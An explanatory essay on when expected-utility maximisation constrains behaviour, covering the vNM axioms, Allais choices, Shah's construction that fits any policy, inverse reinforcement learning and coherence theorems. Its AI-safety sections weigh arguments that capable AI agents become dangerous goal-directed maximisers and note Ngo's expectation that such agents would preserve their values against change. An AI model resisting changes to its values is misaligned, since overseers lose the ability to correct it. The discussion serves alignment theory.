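# When expected-utility maximisation determines what happens, and when it is only a redescription

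## What expected-utility maximisation is, and two ways it can fail to matter

Expected-utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. The chooser assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for the outcomes she prefers. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the option leads to it, and adds the products. She then takes the option with the largest sum. Economists use the rule to model consumers, gamblers and buyers of insurance, and many philosophers treat it as the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The chooser, or agent, can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program.

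In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that extra money is worth less to a person the more she already has. His example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. A rich man has good reason to buy it and a pauper does not. Bernoulli started from utilities and worked towards choices. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead started from a person's preferences and proved under what conditions she can be described as maximising expected utility. After that proof, calling someone a maximiser no longer implied anything about what went on in her head. Whether we can infer anything from the label about what she will do, or what will come of it, varies from case to case.

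### An insurance decision

A householder with wealth of 100 faces a 10% chance of a fire that would cost her 64. An insurer offers to cover the whole loss. The outcomes are amounts of final wealth, and her utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, is the square root of wealth. This produces Bernoulli's effect, because the 28 that takes her from 36 to 64 adds 2 to her utility, but she then needs another 36 to gain 2 more.

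A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Going without cover is a lottery with a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 36. Buying cover at a premium of 7 is a lottery too, though a dull one, with 93 as its only outcome. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A certain wealth of 92.16 has the same utility, since 92.16 is 9.6 squared, so she will pay up to 7.84 to remove the risk. That is 1.44 more than her expected loss of 6.4.

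A policy here is a full rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet, not an insurance contract. Hers includes buying this cover at any premium below 7.84 and refusing it at any premium above that. A world-state is how the world is at one moment, such as the last day of the year, when she owns 93. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions, which here includes the offer, her signature, the payment, and the months with or without a fire. Her utility function depends only on her wealth in the final world-state, but it could have depended on more of the history, such as whether she ever signed anything. The set of things a utility function is allowed to depend on is its outcome domain, and how wide that set is matters a lot.

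### The four axioms and what they prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries, without assuming a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out each axiom.

An agent satisfies completeness if, for any two lotteries, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. How demanding this is depends on what "prefers" means. If a preference is a considered judgement, people often have none. If it is only a disposition to choose, every agent satisfies completeness, because anyone who has to choose will choose something.

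Transitivity requires that, for any lotteries A, B and C, if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence is that an agent who violates transitivity is open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her with a sure loss.

Continuity requires that an agent who ranks A below B and B below C find some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. For the householder, 64 for certain is as good as an even chance of 36 or 100, because the square roots of 36 and 100 average 8, the square root of 64. Some people resist this axiom when the worst outcome is death, insisting that they would accept no chance of dying for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small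 risk of death.

The fourth axiom, independence, has attracted the most argument. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, she must keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Suppose the city tosses a coin before the householder's decision takes effect. If it lands tails, the city pays for her cover and she keeps her 100. If it lands heads, she gets whatever she chose. She prefers cover at 7 to no cover, and independence requires her to keep preferring it when the coin toss is added. Paul Samuelson's classic 1952 defence, as Chris Starmer reconstructs it in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology* (2004), is that she gets the same thing on tails whichever option she picked, so the possibility of tails is no reason to pick one over the other.

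The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. (The standard version covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes.) A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. It justifies a description of the preferences, whatever process produced them. Preferences that satisfy the axioms over a stated outcome domain are called coherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage started from preferences over acts whose consequences depend on unknown facts, and used a longer list of axioms to derive both the agent's probabilities and her utilities.

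The utilities are not quite unique, because multiplying them all by the same positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, leaves every choice unchanged. Other changes alter some choices, even when they preserve the ranking of sure outcomes. For example, squaring the householder's utilities gives wealth itself. Both functions rank 100 above 93 and 93 above 36, but someone whose utility is wealth maximises expected money and pays at most 6.4 for cover.

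Coherence does exclude some behaviour, at least when the outcomes are sums of money. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A person draws one of a hundred tickets. In the first choice, she can have $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. In the second choice, she can have a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 or one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, and the rest pay nothing in either case. Many people choose the gamble with the larger prize. The first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function u over money can fit both.

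### Being describable as a maximiser, and calculating like one

The theorem does not require the householder to calculate anything, or even to know what a square root is. Milton Friedman and Savage applied the theory to gambling and insurance in 1948. In a passage that Starmer quotes, they hypothesised that people in such situations "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They held that the only test of this hypothesis was the accuracy of its predictions.

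That standard is reasonable, but the axioms alone give little basis for prediction. As Starmer points out, they mostly constrain how choices fit together, and they seldom determine what someone will do in a particular case. An observer who knows only that the householder is coherent cannot say whether she will buy cover at 7. Someone who maximises expected money is also coherent but would refuse, so the prediction that she will buy depends on her square-root utility function.

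Philosophers disagree about what a utility function is. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma divides them into realists, who think utility is a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, and constructivists, who think it is only a convenient summary of preferences. Only a realist can say that a person has utilities but fails to maximise their expectation. For a constructivist, a person with coherent preferences maximises expected utility just by acting on them, and a person with incoherent preferences has no utility function to maximise. "She maximises expected utility" can therefore be a claim about her psychology or about the pattern of her choices, and evidence about the pattern is not automatically evidence about her psychology.

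Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have objected that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one, because an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented, with different degrees of belief, as failing to maximise it. As a rough illustration, suppose the householder has a neighbour who values money in proportion to its amount but treats the 10% risk as if it were 12.25%. He too will pay up to 7.84 for cover, so nobody could tell the two apart from this offer alone. But to insure against a 10% chance of losing 36, she will pay at most 3.96, while he will pay up to 4.41. Zynda's rival descriptions both fit all of an agent's preferences, so no further offer could rule either out.

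Much of this concerns what goes on inside the agent and can be set aside when the question is what happens. If the householder buys cover at 7, her wealth at the end of the year is the same whether she did the sum or followed her aunt's list of acceptable premiums. The process matters once it leads to a different choice. The two methods look alike while the risk of fire stays at 10%, but if it doubles to 20%, someone who redoes the sum will pay up to 15.36, while someone who still follows the list will turn down an offer at 10.

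### The description may be idle, or the outcome may be the same anyway

Suppose someone defines the householder's utility as 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. She then maximises utility whether she buys at 7 or refuses, and even if she buys at 9 and refuses at 5. This is an idle description, a claim that an agent maximises expected utility which would fit whatever the agent did. A short construction gives one for any policy. The claim isn't false, but nobody can use it to predict her next choice, because nobody can write down the utility function until she has made that choice.

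By contrast, a purchase at 8 or a refusal at 7 would refute the square-root description. Some weaker claims can still be refuted, such as the claim that she maximises the expectation of some function that increases with her final wealth. This is compatible with buying or refusing at 7, but not with buying at 7 and refusing the same cover at 5. Thoma describes how a description loses content when the theorist may divide outcomes as finely as she likes. For example, the Allais chooser becomes coherent again if winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

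A description can pass this test and still make no difference to events. The householder may truly maximise the expected square root of her wealth, and a careful observer who could have refuted that claim may have failed to, yet she may end up exactly where she would have if she had not been maximising it. To tell whether her maximising made a difference, we need to specify what she would do instead. We can compare her with a maximiser of expected money, for whom going without cover is worth 93.6.

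| Offer | Householder (9.6 without cover) | Maximiser of expected money (93.6 without cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover at 5 | Buys (9.75) | Buys (95) |
| Cover at 7 | Buys (9.64) | Refuses (93) |
| Cover at 8 | Refuses (9.59) | Refuses (92) |
| Compulsory cover at 7 | Insured | Insured |

The two choose differently only when the premium lies between 6.4 and 7.84. Even there, the comparison shows the effect of the utility function's shape rather than of maximising, because both are maximising something. To find out what maximising contributes, we have to compare the householder with someone who does not weigh outcomes by their probabilities, such as a person who tosses a coin over every offer. Compared with the coin-tosser, her maximising makes a difference at a premium of 5, because she always buys and he buys half the time. Compared with a person who insures out of habit, whatever the price,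 it makes no difference at 5 or 7, but it does at 8, where she declines. The claim that her maximising matters at a premium of 5 is therefore neither true nor false until the speaker says which of these people she would otherwise have been.

Expected-utility maximisation can also change what someone does without leaving her better off. With cover at 7, the householder finishes the year with 93. The maximiser of expected money, who went without cover, finishes with 100 nine times in ten and with 36 the tenth time, so in most years he ends up with 7 more than she does. The traditional reply is that over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average utility per round will very probably be close to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to this reply, including that people face many decisions only once or a few times, and that the value of a gain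 in one round may depend on what happened in the others. The second objection applies with some force to the householder, who would not have another 64 to lose after one uninsured fire.

Compulsory cover removes the difference. If the law requires every householder to insure at 7, the woman who would have bought cover, the man who would have refused it and the coin-tosser all finish with 93. The square-root description is still true of the woman and correctly predicts what she would do if the law were repealed, but it has no bearing on how much money she has in December.

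## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function

The idle description of the householder, with utility 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, works for any agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the general recipe in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah objects that modelling a machine as an expected-utility maximiser adds no information about it, because we can model any agent as one. The objection answers an argument that we should model machines much cleverer than people this way, since we could not expect to find inconsistencies in their choices, and that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous.

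### Building the utility function from the policy

The recipe starts from a complete policy, which specifies one action for every history the agent could have behind it. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of U over all its steps. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most any action can score. An agent that departs from the policy scores 0 at the step where it departs. The policy therefore maximises total utility. If the number of steps is fixed, this holds however chance events turn out, because the agent still scores 1 at each step.

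One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. At every step, its utility function gives 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else. The robot always twitches, so it perfectly maximises expected utility. Nobody can exploit it either, because its utility function gives no value to anything that could be taken from it, such as a toolbox. Shah's other examples are an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that looks up each action in a table of random entries.

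Leike, Krueger and colleagues used this device before Shah, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), to show that some reward function would make a machine behave as its user intends. They took the set H of all histories in which the machine behaves acceptably, and imagined rewarding the machine every few steps if and only if its history belonged to H. If H is not empty, a machine that maximises this reward will stay inside it. They warned that this proves only that a suitable function exists, not that a machine could learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

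One of that paper's authors pointed out, in a comment on Shah's post, that the recipe needs a correction when an agent's choices affect how long it lasts. Suppose the third twitch will break the robot, but resting at step three would let it run for ten steps. Always twitching earns 3, while resting once and twitching the other nine times earns 9, so always twitching no longer maximises utility. The fix assigns 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy. Resting at step three then earns 2, and twitching until the robot breaks is optimal again. Shah had assumed an agent that never stops, and either version works in that case.

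### Why the axioms exclude so little

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms excluded some behaviour when the outcomes were sums of money, but they allow the twitching robot. Shah explains that this is because most of the axioms concern lotteries. In a deterministic world, each action leads to one history for certain. If we know only which histories the agent picks, continuity and independence don't apply, and the agent's preferences over outcomes need only be transitive. An observer can always construct a transitive ranking by placing the history the agent brought about above the ones it passed up.

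Even someone who trades in circles can be described as maximising a utility function. Suppose a woman pays a penny to swap an orange for an apple, another to swap the apple for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original orange. This is called a money pump, and it leaves her with the same orange and threepence less. If the outcomes are pieces of fruit, she prefers the apple to the orange, the pear to the apple and the orange to the pear, and no utility function can represent those preferences. If the outcomes are whole histories, there is no cycle, because holding the orange after three swaps is a different history from holding it after none. Her trades then maximise any utility function that ranks the three-swap history highest.

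Shah concludes that we cannot infer that an agent is goal-directed from the fact that it maximises some utility function. A goal-directed agent acts to make certain outcomes in the world more likely across varied circumstances, and the robot does not. Even an intelligent agent need not be goal-directed, since in principle it could accurately predict the effects of its actions without those predictions affecting what it did. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is an empirical claim about the people or processes that produce agents, and the theorem does not support it. He also expects that an agent with an explicit utility function stored inside it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

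The recipe also weakens a common argument that a machine with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose the function assigns a 1 or a 0 to each possible history, and its only mistake is to assign a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst the mistake can cause is a stubbed toe. The argument works only if the mistake is about something much more general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah argues that functions with mistakes of this kind are a small and special group, and that they all produce goal-directed behaviour.

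### Dividing outcomes more finely

Philosophers had met the same difficulty earlier, in arguments about people. James Dreier's *Rational Preference* (1996) argues that a person's choices cannot reveal an intransitive preference. Suppose she takes X when the alternative is Y, Y when the alternative is Z, and Z when the alternative is X. To conclude that her preferences are circular, an observer has to assume that the Y she turned down is the same as the Y she later took. But the occasions differ in their timing and in what else was available, and she may care about either. Perhaps she ranks "Y when I could have had X" below "Y when I could have had Z". No behaviour could show how she ranks those two, because offering her a choice between them would change what else she could have had.

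Dreier proposes asking her whether the timing and the alternatives mattered to her. If she says they didn't, her preferences are intransitive after all. This restores some content, but only by using evidence other than her choices, and no such evidence exists for a twitching robot.

Finer outcomes are often the natural way to describe what someone cares about. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one when a large slice is also available. In the other, a person accepts an invitation to tea, but stays at home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both violate the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from a larger set still be chosen from any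 smaller set that contains it. Both choices are sensible because the guest has a rule of never taking the largest slice, and the other person learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

We can make the guest consistent by counting "the medium slice, leaving a larger one" and "the medium slice, leaving only a smaller one" as different outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin object that the two plates then have no outcomes in common, so the contraction property holds vacuously. It would also hold for a guest who chose slices at random.

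The Allais choices give a numerical example. In Allais's version, as Baccelli and Mongin present it, the prizes are in French francs. We can assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 10 to 100 million and 15 to 500 million. The last column of the table gives "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million" its own utility of −50.

| Option | Chances | Expected utility, one kind of nothing | Expected utility, two kinds of nothing |
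|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, sure prize | 100 million for certain | 10 | 10 |
| Choice 1, gamble | 10% of 500 million, 89% of 100 million, 1% of nothing | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Choice 2, smaller prize | 11% of 100 million, 89% of nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Choice 2, larger prize | 10% of 500 million, 90% of nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the sure prize in Choice 1 and a chance at the larger prize in Choice 2. No set of utilities fits both choices if winning nothing counts as a single outcome, but the utilities in the table fit both once it is split into two outcomes.

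The problem is that we chose the −50 to fit the person's choice. Any figure below −40 would have worked, and if the person had taken the gamble in Choice 1, any figure above −40 would have worked. We can also fit someone who takes the gamble in Choice 1 and the smaller prize in Choice 2. For her, we lower the utility of 500 million to 10.5 and set the utility of "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million" at 6, as if she took some pleasure in a bold failure. If we treat every outcome of nothing as the same, expected-utility maximisation is compatible with only two of the four possible pairs of choices. Once we distinguish two kinds of nothing, it is compatible with all four, so describing someone as a maximiser no longer rules out any of them.

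People do feel regret, so the finer outcomes may still be the right ones. If we had an independent measure of how much a person would regret losing a sure fortune, the −50 would be a hypothesis that her choices could refute. Baccelli and Mongin similarly ask defenders of redescription to develop the idea using economists' existing theories of regret and disappointment. They find that the developed version can keep the axiom that Allais attacked or reproduce his choices, but not both.

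### Which differences may count

John Broome saw that describing outcomes more finely could leave the axioms with no content, and he proposed a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Under his rule, which Wolfgang Schwarz quotes in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care about good manners, so the guest's two medium slices are different outcomes. Unless there is a reason to prefer an orange obtained through three swaps, the woman's two oranges are the same outcome and her preferences are circular. The Allais case depends on whether it is rational to mind having given up a sure fortune, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether the chooser is coherent.

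Broome's rule lets the coherence requirement exclude some preferences, but it relies on a judgement about which preferences are rational, which many decision theorists had hoped to avoid. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses the position that Broome calls moderate Humeanism, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Broome argues that nobody can sustain this position, because coherence excludes nothing until someone decides which outcomes are the same, and on his rule that means declaring some preferences irrational in themselves. Mamou thinks the argument has some force but does not defeat the position.

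Schwarz rejects Broome's rule. He imagines a person who prefers x to y although rationality requires her to be indifferent. She chooses x when she can and would pay to get it. Broome's rule gives x and y the same utility, so it classes her as violating expected-utility theory whenever she pays. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she does exactly what she should, given her desires, and that her desires are at fault. He accepts that any behaviour fits the unrestricted theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. On his account, economists and philosophers mean different things by "utility". Economists want to predict what consumers will buy, so they let utility depend only on material goods. Philosophers let it depend on everything the agent cares about, and the resulting theory predicts nothing by itself.

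The same dispute arises over people who are unusually sensitive to risk. Lara Buchak has proposed a rule for them called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) is p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p², unlikely improvements count for much less. Suppose r(p) is p² and winning nothing counts as the same outcome in both choices. The gamble in Choice 1 is then worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.1² × 5 = 9.85, which is less than the sure prize's 10. In Choice 2, the chance of the smaller prize is worth 0.121 and the chance of the larger one is worth 0.15, so the rule produces Allais's choices without redescribing any outcomes.

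Buchak holds that such people are rational and that expected-utility theory cannot capture their preferences. Richard Pettigrew replies that it can, if the outcomes include more detail. For instance, we can give "100 million, won on an 11% chance" a utility of 1.1 and "500 million, won on a 10% chance" a utility of 1.5. The ordinary expected utilities are then 0.121 and 0.15, the same values that Buchak's rule gives. The drawback is that 100 million francs has a utility of 10 when it is certain and 1.1 when it is won on an 11% chance.

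If capturing someone's preferences only means finding some outcomes and utilities that fit them, Pettigrew was bound to succeed, because anyone's preferences can be captured that way. But his redescription is testable in a way that the −50 was not. It derives all the finer utilities from one weighting and one set of utilities for money, so a few more choices could refute it, just as they could refute Buchak's rule. How finely a theorist divides the outcomes matters less here than how freely she may assign utilities to them.

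### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists meet this problem in practice in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what a person wants from what she does. They look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell point out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that one awkward solution is always available, because every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere.

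This solution works even if outcomes are not finely divided. A householder who is indifferent between all amounts of wealth could buy cover at 9, refuse it at 5, and still maximise expected utility. Total indifference also fits the neighbour who tosses a coin over every offer. Shah's recipe excludes this neighbour because it requires one definite action after each history. The Allais choices refute expected utility over money only if the preferences behind them are strict, and the choices alone do not show that they are. We normally ignore the possibility of indifference because we assume that people prefer more money to less, which is already an assumption about their goals.

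In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the further assumption that the person is good at getting what she wants. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

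The householder who buys insurance at a price of 7 but refuses it at 8 may therefore be a perfect planner whose utility is the square root of her wealth. She may also want to be poor and always choose the worst way to achieve that, or she may want nothing and be following her aunt's list.

It is tempting to say that the simplest explanation should win. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three rather silly pairs are barely more complex than the policy:

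- a planner that always outputs π, with zero reward
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 otherwise
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with that same reward function reversed

The middle pair is Shah's construction again. Reversing both halves of any other pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so the claim that someone wants the opposite of what a sensible account says, and is very bad at getting it, is about as simple as the sensible account. These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.

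Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine by a different amount. People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone.

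### How much counterfactual behaviour restores

A natural reply is that these constructions work only because we have too little evidence. We see only one sequence of actions from an agent, and some utility function will always fit it. If we also knew what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, the claim that it maximises utility would have some content.

Such knowledge excludes particular utility functions, but not all of them. The householder's purchase at 7 fits both the square root of wealth and a much greater fear of fire, and knowing that she would refuse at 8 helps to separate them. But Shah's recipe starts from the complete policy, including the agent's responses to offers that nobody will ever make, and Armstrong and Mindermann also let their observer know the whole policy from the start. Further facts about what the agent would do only add entries to the list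 of 1s.

Changing what the agent's actions lead to is more informative. Suppose we cannot tell whether the householder values her wealth or just enjoys signing contracts. We could offer her cover without a signature, and a contract without cover. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we can determine an optimal agent's reward function, up to a harmless rescaling, by observing the agent under every possible link between actions and consequences. This assumes that the reward function stays the same across environments, since otherwise we could write a new list of 1s for each. It also assumes that the agent chooses optimally. A perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward behaves exactly like a perfect planner in every environment, so we cannot tell them apart however many environments we observe.

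Dividing outcomes finely also limits the evidence we can get from choices. We can ask what the Allais chooser would do with other prizes and odds, but we can offer her "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million" only if she has a sure 100 million to give up. So we can never use her choices to test that outcome's utility in a setting without the sure prize.

*Rational choice* tries to derive constraints from hypothetical choices. It defines a person's choices as rational if any outcome she could reach through a sequence of decisions is one she would have chosen directly from all the sequence's possible outcomes. This yields constraints on her choices between ends that the paper calls "weak but non-vacuous", and they do not include the contraction property that the polite guest violated. The woman who traded her orange in a circle fails the test if her three swaps don't count as part of the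 outcome, since she would presumably not choose an orange and a loss of threepence over an orange and no loss. If the swaps do count, she can say that she would have chosen them too.

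## Fixing what the utility function may depend on

The householder's choices could refute the claim that she maximises some increasing function of her final wealth, but not the claim that she maximises some function of everything that happens, because only the first claim limits what her utility may depend on.

In general, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility can rule out some behaviour if the person making it fixes the outcome domain, for example as sums of money, before examining the behaviour. Otherwise, they can split an outcome in two wherever two choices conflict, as we did when we distinguished two kinds of winning nothing for the Allais chooser. They also have to exclude total indifference, which fits any behaviour over any domain.

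Most of the debate about which domain to fix has been over whether utility should depend on world-states or on whole histories.

### World-states and whole histories

The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares the two in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a response to Shah's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that strong optimisation would remove any incoherence that people could easily spot in a machine, because incoherent behaviour is wasteful. Ngo points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not directly apply to this argument, because they concern preferences at a single moment between outcomes of which only one will happen, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what an agent does over time. Ngo considers two ways of extending the axioms to behaviour.

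One is to treat world-states as the outcomes. Each world-state s has a fixed value r(s), and the utility of being in it is

V(s) = r(s) + the expected utility of the next state, if the agent takes the best available action.

The agent is coherent if a single assignment of values makes every choice it has made the best one by this equation. Its past matters only as evidence about the present and the future.

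The other is to treat whole histories as the outcomes. On this definition Shah's construction applies, so no set of choices is incoherent.

Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an earlier remark by Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, about a person with circular preferences between three Californian cities who wastes a lot of money on taxis. Ngo's traveller may simply like round trips if the outcomes are histories, but her behaviour is incoherent if they are world-states and she could have stayed where she was.

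Let f, j and b be the values she places on a day in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and let c be the value she places on $50. If she keeps circling the three cities, making one $50 trip a day, she averages (f + j + b)/3 − c per day. If she settles in the city she values most, she averages the largest of f, j and b, which is at least their mean. Settling is therefore better by at least c per day, whatever the three values are.

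Yudkowsky used circular travel as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that he did not have utility functions over whole histories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires a utility function to depend on world-states rather than histories. That restriction needs a separate argument, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

### What is wrong with world-states

Ngo has three objections to the definition in terms of world-states. The least serious is that an agent's utility function may change. Blackmail or brain damage could change what the traveller wants between one trip and the next, and she would then have no circular preferences at any one moment. Ngo does not apply this objection to very capable machines, because he expects them to preserve their values. The better an agent is at getting what it values, the more it stands to lose if its values change.

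Ngo gives more weight to the fact that many sensible goals concern histories. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No world-state contains enough information to determine whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readings may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo adds that almost everyone follows some moral rules about how to act, which are easier to describe as preferences between histories.

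A smaller example shows why values for world-states cannot capture such goals. Suppose a woman wants to spend Saturday and Sunday in the same city and doesn't mind which. Sunday in San Francisco has to be worth more to her than Sunday in San Jose if she spends Saturday in San Francisco, and less if she spends Saturday in San Jose. No fixed pair of values for Sunday can meet both conditions.

A sensible agent therefore need not maximise a function of world-states. The claim that an agent does so is still testable, and the woman with the weekend plans is a counterexample. Claims about goals that concern history can be testable too. Suppose we claim that the author's utility depends only on the number of years in which somebody reads the book, and increases with that number. She would refute this by buying up the last copies and burning them. With histories as outcomes, the description is empty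 only when utility may depend on any difference between them.

Ngo's remaining objection is that no world-state ever exactly recurs. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is a little older and remembers the trip, so she is in a new state, which she may value more than the one she left. Every choice is then between new outcomes, so no series of choices can be inconsistent. The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about such differences, though we normally ignore them. If a man refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call him inconsistent, even though he now has both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one.

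We cannot solve this by leaving memories out of the state. An agent may go from a good place to a bad one to learn something useful, then return. If the state leaves out its memories, the trip looks pointless because the agent ends where it began.

Ngo concludes that the claim about capable agents would have to restrict the utility function to features of the world that humans consider important, excluding those that extend over time. The standard arguments for coherence would then no longer apply. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the post's overall argument.

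We have to choose which categories the utility function may depend on, but the resulting claim can still be tested. "She maximises a function of which city she is in and how much money she has" ignores sunburn, yet the traveller's choices can refute it if she prefers having more money. The axioms do not determine the categories, so the claim can also be false of a perfectly coherent agent who cares about sunburn.

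### When only the final state has value

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell give a small result about what a fixed domain excludes. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps. It can see the current state at each step, and its policy may depend on that state and the time. Each action leads with certainty to one next state. Only the final state has value.

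The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. Every policy is optimal under such total indifference, so we have to exclude that case anyway.

Suppose an agent can move from any of three states, A, B and C, to any of the three, and the states have values a, b and c. With one step left, a policy that moves the agent from A to B is optimal only if b is at least as large as both a and c. Each choice gives inequalities of this kind.

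| Policy | From A | From B | From C | Consequence for the values | Unequal values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | A | B | C | a = b = c | None |
| Go round | B | C | A | a = b = c | None |
| Stay in A or B, but leave C for A | A | B | A | a = b, and c is no larger | 1, 1, 0 |
| Always go to A | A | A | A | a is at least as large as b and c | 2, 1, 0 |

If an agent always stays put, A, B and C must have equal values. Staying in A when it could have gone to B implies that A is at least as good as B, and staying in B when it could have gone to A implies the reverse. The same holds for every other pair. If the agent instead moves from C to A, none of its choices implies that C is as good as the others, and values of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit its behaviour.

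The general proof starts at the last step and works backwards. Let V(S, t) be the highest final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. At the final time T, V(S, T) is just the value of S. At earlier times,

V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the largest V. So the final state it reaches must be worth at least as much as every other final state it could still have reached. Taken over every starting state and time, some of these inequalities will imply, either directly or through a chain of other final states, that two final states are each worth at least as much as the other, and so have the same value. If such chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value.

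If the inequalities don't force all the final states to have equal utility, we can group together the states that must be equal. The remaining inequalities cannot form a cycle among the groups, because a cycle would have forced those groups to be equal too. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best. The policy is optimal when these numbers are the utilities, and they are not all the same, which completes the proof.

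This proof doesn't involve anyone trading with the agent or trying to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer people who dismiss coherence arguments because nobody will really run a money pump on them.

The theorem alone excludes few policies. With three states and one step left, there are 27 possible policies, and 21 of them are optimal for some utility function that doesn't value all final states equally. The six exceptions send the three starting states to three different final states. With ten states there are ten billion policies, and only about 0.04% are exceptions. If we also assume that no two final states are equally good, a policy is optimal only if it goes to the same state from everywhere. That leaves three policies out of 27, or ten out of ten billion. In this example, most of the restriction therefore comes from assuming that the agent isn't indifferent between any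 two outcomes.

We also need to know what the agent would do from different starting points. If we see only one run, which ends in B, we can fit it by giving B a value of 1 and everything else 0. Knowing the complete policy helps once the utility function may depend only on the final state, although it did not help in the previous section, because Shah's recipe built a utility function from the policy.

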